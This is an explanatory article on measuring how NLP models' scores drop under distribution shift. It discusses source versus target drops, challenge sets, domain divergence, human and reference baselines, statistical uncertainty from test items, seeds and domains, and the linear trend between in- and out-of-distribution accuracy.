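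A small average drop can also hide large individual drops, especially when label proportions change. In the main experiment, a fifth of the questions in every question-answering domain had no answer in the passage. Calderon and colleagues also tested the domains with their original proportions of unanswerable questions, which ranged from 5% to 40%. RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its largest source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its largest target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. The average stayed small because shifts to easier domains offset shifts to harder ones.

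Larger models generally had higher scores and smaller drops, particularly in classification. From RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (355 million), the average drop fell from 3.5 to 3.0 points for sentiment and from 2.6 to 1.5 for inference. Hendrycks and colleagues had found no such benefit for BERT and ALBERT, but they measured only source drops, on fewer pairs of domains. The drops also depended on the size of the training set and on whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

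For fine-tuned models, the classic scenario was the most common and accounted for more than half of the shifts in most tasks. If the training domain made no difference, ST would equal TT apart from noise, and each scenario would occur about a quarter of the time when the domains clearly differed in difficulty. So the high share of classic shifts is good evidence that the training domain matters. In question answering and question generation, however, all four scenarios were common.

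### How much of the drop comes from difficulty

The in-domain difference explained between 27% and 96% of the variation in source drops. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often results from moving to a harder domain.

These percentages are easy to misread because the in-domain difference is one of the two parts of the source drop, so some correlation is built in. If a model had a target drop of exactly 20 points on every shift, the in-domain difference would explain 100% of the variation in source drops, even though every shift hurt performance. Calderon and colleagues warn in an appendix that a high R² doesn't mean the target drop is zero. The in-domain difference also explained the least variation, less than half, in the two sentiment tasks, which had the largest average drops.

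The appendix also shows when the source drop varies more than the target drop. Since SS and TT come from the same set of domains, they have the same variance, and

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2[Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)].

The source drop therefore varies more if the cross-domain score follows the target's in-domain score more closely than the source's. It did so in most of the experiments. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between ST and TT was 0.68 or higher in five of the seven tasks, while the correlation between ST and SS never exceeded 0.31. The review classifier's 92% on appliances would thus be a poor guide to its score on films. The film score of another classifier trained on film reviews would usually be a better guide.

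### Whether challenge sets overstate the problem

Calderon and colleagues argue that challenge sets make models look more fragile than they are. The makers of these sets choose hard examples, so the in-domain difference tends to be positive, and most studies report only the source drop. When Calderon and colleagues averaged only the shifts to the hardest domains, the source drop was very large and the target drop was much smaller.

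However, their benchmark deliberately leaves out challenge sets, so this conclusion extrapolates from ordinary but hard domains. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They trained two inference models on MNLI, then fine-tuned them on a small number of examples from one challenge set at a time. One set added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which changes the word overlap but not the meaning. Another added "and false is not true". After 100 such examples, one of the models, ESIM, had recovered over 90% of its performance drop on both sets and still did well on MNLI.

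ESIM could handle these sentences once it had seen a few, so most of the source drop must have been a target drop. The raw gap did not overstate the effect of the shift in these two cases. Further training hardly helped on sets with spelling errors or very long premises. The models scored low on those sets because they found them difficult even with suitable training data, which fits the argument of Calderon and colleagues better. But people can easily read a misspelt word, so difficulty in this sense is partly a limitation of the model.

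The source drop also matters in practice because a company's customers experience all of it, whatever its cause. If the classifier gets 19 of every 100 film reviews wrong, customers are affected by all 19 errors, even if a classifier trained on film reviews would still get 16 wrong. Calderon and colleagues themselves describe the source drop as the degradation that people observe in practice. The target drop is more useful for deciding how to reduce the errors. In this example, collecting film reviews for training would recover about 3 points, and further improvement would need a better model or human checking.

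### Predicting the drop from the distance between domains

Measuring a target drop requires labelled data from the target. If the distance between two domains reliably predicted the drop, unlabelled text would be enough. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two domains and M(w) is their average, the divergence is

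JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)].

The measure is zero when the word frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge. Calderon and colleagues calculated it from the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the". For fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the source drop was 0.43 for sentiment and 0.53 for aspect-based sentiment, but between −0.02 and 0.09 for the other five tasks. Correlations with the target drop were higher, at 0.73 for sentiment and 0.38 for title generation, but still below 0.2 for four tasks.

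One reason for the difference is that the divergence is symmetric. It has the same value from A to B as from B to A, so it can't predict that a model will lose points in one direction and gain them in the other. The in-domain difference changes sign when the direction is reversed.

*Domain Divergences* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion after comparing 12 measures across 130 pairings of training and test domains. Measures based on word frequencies were reliable indicators of the drop, and measures based on the internal representations of newer models were even better. The tasks were sentiment analysis, part-of-speech tagging and recognising names. Calderon and colleagues also found one of their stronger correlations in sentiment analysis, so the choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement.

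Similarity to the pretraining data is an even less reliable guide. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) measured how similar a range of benchmarks were to two large pretraining corpora. Similarity correlated with higher performance on multilingual datasets, but on the other benchmarks the similarity measures correlated neither with accuracy nor with each other.

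### When no model can be trained on the target

Many test sets are too small to train on, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model from the beginning. Researchers then need another estimate of how much harder the new test is. If R is the score of a reference, either people or another model, on the same two test sets, they can calculate

adjusted gap = (S_ID − S_OOD) − (R_ID − R_OOD).

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, used people as the reference. They studied SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. For new test sets, they had crowdworkers write questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, following almost the same procedure as the original dataset. They then tested more than 100 existing models. The table shows the average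 drops in F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one:

| New source | Drop for models | Drop for people | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

Miller and colleagues also collected new questions about Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on these differed from their scores on the original test set by only 1.5 points on average, so small differences in how the questions were collected can't explain the large drops on Reddit and Amazon. The "people" in the table were the researchers themselves, who answered about 1,000 questions per set after practising on 500. They scored much higher than crowdworkers had on the original dataset, so a different group might have lost more points on the new texts.

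Human scores can also correct for differences in difficulty between two years of the same exam. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. To measure how much the difficulty had changed, they plotted the 2024 score against the 2025 score at each percentile of human contestants. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to contamination, since the older problems had been online for longer. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. The method assumes the contestants were equally good in both years, and it has only 30 AIME problems per edition to work with.

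The main weakness of human scores is that people and models find different things difficult. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three human solvers got right. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic marking, found that agreement between human markers on a question didn't reliably predict how well language models agreed with them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Kordi and colleagues found that most human indicators of difficulty, such as school level, were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with difficulty for models. Two test sets that people find equally hard may therefore differ in difficulty for a model.

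A reference model avoids this problem, provided that its own training doesn't favour either test set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B to check that GSM1k was as easy as GSM8K, the older benchmark it imitates. Both models' training data predates GSM8K, and their scores on the two sets differed little. But few models have training data that old, and these two are so weak at arithmetic that their scores would barely differ even if one set were moderately harder. As a second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set was probably no harder.

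With a newer reference model, the subtraction can instead remove too much. In the BOSS experiments, the gap between Amazon and DynaSent was 43.6 points for T5-large and 11.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives an adjusted gap of 32.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining data may have included many Amazon reviews. If so, part of its 11.1-point gap comes from distribution shift, and the adjusted gap is too small.

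Researchers with a small labelled sample from the target can use Liu and colleagues' method, fine-tuning the model on some of the examples and testing it on the rest. If a hundred examples close the gap, the new test wasn't inherently too hard. If they don't, the sample may have been too small or the task may be hard for that model. A model may also close the gap without learning the task. On a challenge set about numbers, 100 examples closed ESIM's gap, but accuracy on the original test set fell substantially. More than a third of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of these had the label "neutral", so learning a few such rules was enough for a high score. Similarly, if nearly all the examples in a sample have the same label, the model can score well by learning to give that answer.

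The sample added to the training data must also be large enough to affect the model. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data changed accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. This is some evidence against a large shift, but the additions made up only about 2% of the training data, which already had 50,000 images.

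Statistical methods can divide a performance drop more finely. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides it among three causes: hard but familiar examples became more frequent, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, and some examples were rare or absent in training. Its experiments used tabular data and images. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) proposes another way to divide the drop, but researchers can apply it to text only after reducing each text to a few numbers or concepts.

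### Absolute, relative and chance-corrected gaps

Subtracting a reference's drop assumes that a harder test costs everyone the same number of points. This is unlikely if one model scores 95% and another is close to guessing. The same problem arises when comparing the gaps of two models. Suppose a second review classifier scores 70% on appliances and 60% on films, where half the reviews in each set are positive. With c as the score from guessing, here 50%, different formulas give different answers about which classifier is more robust:

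| Formula | First classifier (92 → 81) | Second classifier (70 → 60) | Classifier with the smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap: S_ID − S_OOD | 11 points | 10 points | Second |
| Relative gap: (S_ID − S_OOD) / S_ID | 12.0% | 14.3% | First |
| Chance-corrected gap: (S_ID − S_OOD) / (S_ID − c) | 26.2% | 50.0% | First |
| Error ratio: (100 − S_OOD) / (100 − S_ID) | 2.4 | 1.3 | Second |

The absolute gap gives the number of additional errors per 100 reviews, which is what matters for estimating the cost of using a classifier in a new domain. The chance-corrected gap shows that the second classifier loses half of its advantage over guessing. It is also useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels, since 60% is a weak score with two labels and a much better one with ten. If guessing would score differently on the two test sets, each score needs its own value of c:

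chance-corrected gap = 1 − (S_OOD − c_OOD) / (S_ID − c_ID).

The correction becomes unstable when the ID score is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The relative gap is harder to interpret. It uses zero as the bottom of the scale, although a classifier that guesses between two equally common labels gets 50%. It can also make a drop look smaller than the error ratio does, even though accuracy and error rate contain the same information. The first classifier loses 12% of its correct answers, but its errors more than double.

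Only absolute gaps add up in the way the source drop does. For the shift from A to B, the relative source drop is 15/90 = 16.7%. The relative target drop is 5/80 = 6.3% and the relative in-domain difference is 10/90 = 11.1%, which add up to 17.4%. The scores that remain can be multiplied instead:

ST/SS = (ST/TT) × (TT/SS), or 75/90 = (75/80) × (80/90).

No formula can determine which of two models is more robust when their ID scores differ, so some researchers use effective robustness, which compares a model with the trend across many models. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no standard definition or unified metric for robustness, which makes studies hard to compare. If researchers publish the ID score, the OOD score and the chance level for each test set, readers can at least calculate any of these gaps themselves.

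## How many test examples, training runs and training examples are needed

The scores in these formulas are estimates. On a different sample of film reviews, the review classifier might have scored 79% or 83% instead of 81%. More test examples reduce this uncertainty. Training the classifier again on the same appliance reviews in a different order would produce a slightly different classifier with a slightly different gap, and more training runs reduce the uncertainty from this source. Adding training examples instead changes the true gap.

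### Test examples

If a model answers a share p of n independent test items correctly, the standard error of its score is √[p(1 − p)/n]. This is roughly how far the measured score tends to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited number of such items. The ID and OOD sets contain different items, so their squared errors add up:

SE(gap) = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table shows it for a model that scores 90% ID and 80% OOD, with sets of different sizes:

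| ID items | OOD items | Standard error (points) | Gap with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 1.9 | 10 ± 3.7 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 1.8 | 10 ± 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 10 ± 2.2 |
| 1,070 | 1,430 | 1.4 | 10 ± 2.7 |

Using ten times as many ID items hardly changes the interval, because the 500 OOD items account for 88% of the variance in the first row. Adding 1,500 OOD items helps far more than adding 18,000 ID items. The last row has the same total number of items as the first, but divides them almost evenly. Most real studies look like the first row or worse, because ID items can be held out from the training data, while researchers have to collect and label OOD items separately.

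Researchers can also use the formula before an experiment to find the smallest gap they could detect. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will be significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.3 points in the first row. To detect a drop from 90% to 87% with the same probability, they would need about 1,770 items in each set.

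The formula assumes that the items are independent, but reading-comprehension sets often have many questions about the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds a term for items in the same group that tend to be right or wrong together. With s for the score on an item, s̄ for the average score and c for the group, the corrected standard error is

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

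On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error by 10%.

If test items come in groups of equal size m, and the scores of items in the same group have a correlation of r, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 500 OOD items are reviews of 50 films, with ten reviews each and a correlation of 0.2. The factor is then 2.8, and the interval in the first row widens from ±3.7 to ±6.0 points.

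### Two models on the same items

The source drop compares scores on different items, but the target drop compares two models on the same items. This allows a paired test, which looks only at the items where one model is right and the other is wrong. If b is the share that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

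SE(paired) = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ]

In the review example, the classifier trained on films scored 84% on film reviews and the one trained on appliances scored 81%. Suppose the test had 1,000 reviews, of which 6% were classified correctly only by the first classifier and 3% only by the second. The paired interval for the target drop is 3 ± 1.9 points. If the developers ignored the pairing, they would get 3 ± 3.3 points and couldn't rule out that the two classifiers were equally good. Pairing also helps when comparing two models' gaps, because both models answer the same ID items and the same OOD items. To get the standard error of the difference between the gaps, researchers calculate the paired standard error on each set, then take the square root of the sum of their squares.

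Models that generate text add another source of noise because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

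Across the model pairs Wang compared, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so generating several answers per question is often an easy way to gain precision. But it doesn't measure how a model would do on other questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature setting to remove the randomness in answers, because this can change the average score and make scores vary more from question to question.

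### Many items from one OOD set do not replace several sets

Suppose a model's score drops by 2, 4, 6 and 20 points on four OOD sets, each from a different domain. The average drop is 8 points, and with 5,000 items in each set, the error from sampling items would be well under a point. But for estimating how much the model typically loses in a new domain, the sample is only four domains. The standard deviation of the four drops is 8.2 points, so the standard error of their mean is 8.2/√4 = 4.1. With four observations, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96, because a standard deviation calculated from so few numbers is itself uncertain. The interval is therefore 8 ± 13 points, or from −5 to 21.

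A fixed number of labelled items therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average drop when the items come from more domains. If true drops vary between domains with a standard deviation of 8 points, an estimate from 2,000 items in one domain has a standard error of about 8 points. With 500 items from each of four domains, the standard error is about 4.1 points, and increasing the number to 5,000 per domain would only reduce it to 4.0.

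The gap can vary this much across real datasets. For Fomin's six prompt datasets with official test sets, it ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The mean gap was 14 points, with an interval of ±10 points.

These intervals rely on the assumption that the test sets are a random, independent sample of the domains that matter. The sets in BOSS don't fit this assumption, because its makers favoured those with the largest drops. Two collections of film reviews aren't independent domains either. With one drop of 20 and three small ones, the distribution may also be far from the bell curve that the multiplier is based on. Publishing all four drops is more informative than publishing only their average, especially since the average would be 4 without the drop of 20.

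A company that will use its classifier only on film reviews doesn't need to test it on other domains. A large and varied sample of film reviews is the right test.

### One hundred runs of the same training

Fine-tuning also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the random starting values of any newly added parameters and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only these two things, and tested every run on MNLI and HANS.

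McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to test for three shortcuts. The first is the word-overlap rule. The second treats any unbroken sequence of words from the premise as implied by the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The third does the same for any complete grammatical part of the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each shortcut, HANS has five types of sentence pair where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one.

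The table shows accuracy in per cent. In every HANS row except the first, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
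| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| – phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, unbroken sequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS, grammatical part | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

The best and worst runs were 1.2 points apart on MNLI but 50 points apart on the word-overlap pairs. Every run answered the same test items, so the sampling of items can't explain this. A team that got the lowest run would conclude that BERT relies almost entirely on word overlap, while a team that got the highest would report a much milder problem. Neither team could have seen from its ID scores that its result was extreme. All 100 runs failed on passive sentences, though, so three runs would have been enough to establish that failure.

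To compare two training methods, researchers can estimate the number of runs they need per method from the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the difference they want to detect, Δ:

R = 2 × [2.8 σ/Δ]²

With σ = 12 points, as for the word-overlap pairs, 23 runs per method are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Many studies use only three. Akhi's accuracy of 75.5% on new types of attack came from three runs with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which gives an interval of about ±8 points. The lower end, 67%, is barely above the 66% that a classifier would score by flagging every prompt.

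A study needs several training runs if it makes claims about a method or a type of model, because another team that follows the same training procedure will get a different run. Developers who have already trained the classifier they will use can test that one alone, since it doesn't matter to them how other runs would have turned out.

### Whether larger models vary less

BERT is small by current standards, and some evidence suggests that larger models vary less between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The larger models' predictions diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never did. However, they measured agreement on ordinary text, which may not carry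 over to out-of-distribution test sets. McCoy's runs agreed with each other on 93% of MNLI labels and still differed out of distribution.

Studies that fine-tuned larger models still found considerable variation. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on audiobooks like those in its training data. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best ID result had the worst OOD result. For an 8-billion-parameter version with three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Results from three runs tend to have a smaller range than results from six, so this isn't clear evidence that the larger model was more stable.

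Ginjala and colleagues also showed that a larger test set does little to reduce the variation between seeds. They measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. When they expanded the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced the groups, the interval from sampling recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

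Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, studied models with 21 to 36 billion parameters, of which only about 4 billion were used for each token. Three fine-tuning runs with the same Greek data scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 reasoning questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe that they had measured, and larger than the ±3.4 points they expected from sampling 1,000 questions. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, but they couldn't afford either. Their estimate of the standard deviation comes from only three runs, one of which scored much lower than the others, so the number of runs needed could be far lower or higher. The benchmark also isn't a clean OOD test, and the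 result mainly shows that scores still vary from run to run at this model size.

ID scores aren't always stable either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on RTE, an inference task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change in the gap between runs comes only from the OOD score.

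### Pretraining is also a single draw

All of McCoy's runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) could test this because it used very small models. Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer networks on artificial statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code number, so the networks had to learn the map from the statements.

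Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The OOD test mixed the two groups. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median network scored 89% ID after fine-tuning. Peak OOD accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Low pretraining loss did little to identify the networks that generalised best, since only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the top 15 for generalisation.

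When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, changing the order of the data, the results mostly varied much less than between pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning one public checkpoint many times could therefore give a precise estimate for that checkpoint but little information about its architecture or pretraining recipe. It is unclear how far this result applies to large models. Yang and Park also found that, in real language models of 160 and 410 million parameters, transferring internal representations from a strong pretraining run to a weak one improved OOD accuracy. This supports their explanation of the differences between runs, but it doesn't show how large those differences are in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which hardly anyone can afford to pretrain twice.

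### Which sample size to increase

Each source of uncertainty needs its own remedy:

| Source of uncertainty | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | More independent items | More answers per item, more training runs |
| Randomness in the model's answers | More answers per item, more items | More training runs if each answers the same few items once and only one run matters |
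| Randomness in fine-tuning | More fine-tuning runs | More test items |
| Randomness in pretraining | More separately pretrained models | More fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint |
| Choice of OOD domains | More OOD sets | More items in each set |

Suppose the gap in the first example varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling of 2,000 ID and 500 OOD items adds a standard error of 1.9 points. One run then estimates the method's average gap with a total standard error of √(3² + 1.9²) = 3.6 points. Five runs reduce it to 2.3, but even 100 runs only reduce it to 1.9, because every run is tested on the same items. After the first few runs, collecting more OOD items would help more than training the model again.

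A significant result in a paired test of two runs doesn't account for randomness in training. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on four amounts of data. With one seed, its error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, a difference of 14 test items. The improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the averages for the four sizes differed by one test item, so the apparent benefit of more data came from one lucky series of runs.

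*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) likewise found paired differences between models that disappeared once the intervals included variation between seeds. The paired tests had correctly shown that the particular trained models differed, but not that they would still differ after retraining.

### More training examples and more prompt examples

The number of training examples affects the gap itself. If the review classifier's developers increase its training set from 1,000 to 20,000 appliance reviews, its scores might rise from 88% to 94% on appliances and from 80% to 83% on films. The gap would grow from 8 to 11 points even though the classifier had improved in both domains, so someone who looked only at the gap would choose the worse classifier.

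Calderon and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data generally raised scores on their benchmark, both in the training domain and in new ones. In the classification tasks, the largest source and target drops tended to shrink with more data, but the average drop didn't change. In summarisation and title generation, the drops grew. Calderon and colleagues attribute this growth to stronger "anchoring" to the source domain, meaning that a model trained on more examples learns more of what is peculiar to that domain. More ID data can therefore improve OOD performance, but by less than it improves ID performance.

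The number of examples in a prompt had a similar effect. In most tasks other than sentiment analysis, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters did better with more examples, whether the examples came from the test domain or another one. The drop in performance from using examples from another domain grew or stayed about the same. A single example often gave worse results than none, particularly for GPT-3.5, perhaps because the model tended to repeat the example's label.

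A model's score falls much less outside its domain when it is prompted with four examples than when it is fine-tuned on thousands. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4 in its training domain and 47.2 in others. GPT-3.5 with four examples scored lower in-domain (52.7) but higher elsewhere (51.9). The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of examples. Calderon and colleagues used only 200 test examples per domain for the prompted models to save money. When GPT-3.5 scores about 92%, as it did in ordinary sentiment analysis, a single source drop has an interval of roughly ±5 points. The averages are more reliable than the largest drops, which partly reflect sampling chance.

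### Whether models that need less data are more robust

A model that reaches a given ID score after seeing few ID examples has had less opportunity to learn their peculiarities, so it might generalise better than a model that needed many more examples to reach the same score. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this idea on 14 datasets from three tasks. They called a model more sample-efficient if it needed fewer ID examples to reach a given ID score, and more robust if it had a higher OOD score at the same ID score.

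Two models rarely have exactly the same ID score. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each one on random subsets of different sizes, tuned the settings separately for every size and drew a curve through the results. They could then read off the OOD score at any ID score. They tried three changes that make models more sample-efficient:

| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
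| Phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt during fine-tuning | More robust with little data | More robust with little data | Not tested |
| Using a larger version of BERT | No clear change | More robust | No clear change |
| Pretraining RoBERTa on more text | More robust | More robust | No clear change |

Each entry is an average over OOD sets. The benefit of prompts disappeared with about 1,000 training examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. Models that had seen no ID examples were also no more robust than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that less exposure to ID data always improves robustness.

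Results for individual pairs of datasets could differ from the average. In sentiment analysis, larger BERT models were more robust on average, but less robust when Liu and colleagues trained them on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb. The larger models were more accurate on SST-2's single sentences (ID) but not on IMDb's much longer reviews (OOD). In question answering, more pretraining data made no difference on average but helped on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

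Sample efficiency is therefore not a reliable substitute for an OOD test. Most of the models in this study were small, and it didn't cover text generation or few-shot prompting, where the relationship could differ.

### Unequal training sets

Differences in training set size can look like differences between domains. Suppose the two review classifiers behind the target drop of 3 points had each trained on 5,000 reviews. If the film classifier had trained on only 1,000, it might have scored 80% on films, against the appliance classifier's 81%, and the target drop would have been −1 points. Film reviews would then seem less useful than appliance reviews for learning to classify film reviews, but only because there were fewer of them.

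To avoid this, the developers can train the appliance classifier on a random 1,000 of its 5,000 reviews, so that both classifiers have the same amount of data. If the appliance classifier then scores 77% on films, the target drop is 80 − 77 = 3 points. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same number of training examples for the same reason. That number ranged from 2,000 per domain for aspect-based sentiment to 50,000 for inference, so their results are easier to compare within a task than across tasks.

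Subsampling limits every domain to the size of the smallest, so the result describes classifiers trained on 1,000 reviews, while the one in use was trained on 5,000. The drop can change with the amount of training data, so it may differ between the two. The subset is also drawn at random, so the developers should repeat the procedure with several subsets. Small training sets can also make fine-tuning less stable. Liu and colleagues suspected this when the largest BERT model showed no advantage in robustness after training on fewer than 1,000 film reviews.

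However, more training data doesn't always reduce the variation between seeds. In the speech experiments, this variation increased on one measure of fairness when Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings. It fell on most measures when they went to 960 hours and included more varied speech.

Developers can train on several sizes in each domain, for example 250, 500 and 1,000 reviews, and compare the resulting curves. This shows whether the target drop is stable or still changing at the largest size available in both domains. Three sizes, two domains and five runs of each combination require 30 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model.

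## Comparing models whose in-distribution scores differ

The review classifier that scores 92% on appliances and 81% on films has a larger gap than the one that scores 70% and 60%, but it makes less than half as many mistakes on film reviews. A classifier that guessed would have no gap, because it would score 50% on both. A small gap is therefore only a good result if the scores are high, although Kumar and Mishra list the plain gap among the standard robustness metrics.

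The model with the higher OOD score isn't necessarily more robust either. The first classifier may do better on film reviews simply by being better at judging reviews of any kind, perhaps because it is larger or had more training data. A company that needs a classifier for film reviews can use the first one whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improves robustness has to check whether the classifier does better on film reviews than other classifiers with the same appliance score.

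### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

Models seldom have the same ID score, so comparing how well they generalise requires a trend across many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 computer vision models and found that the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer set of similar photographs, ID accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For models tested on satellite images from later years than their training images, it explained 98.4%.

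The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new images. Training for longer, changing the architecture or using only 1% of the training images moved a model along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on the new images, but rarely off it. Even simple methods from before deep learning followed the same line.

The line is straight only after both scores are converted to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. The probit of 50% is 0, of 84% about 1, and of 97.7% about 2. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, where a difference of one percentage point matters more. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one error in fifty.

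Miller and colleagues also describe a simple mathematical case in which such a line appears. There are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs with label y are scattered around the point yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ calculates θ·x and answers with its sign. Its accuracy is

S_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so probit is its inverse. The fraction is the ratio of signal to noise in what the classifier measures. Suppose a distribution shift multiplies μ by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centres of the two groups in a random direction. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ and hardly affects the classifier. What remains is

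probit(S_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(S_ID).

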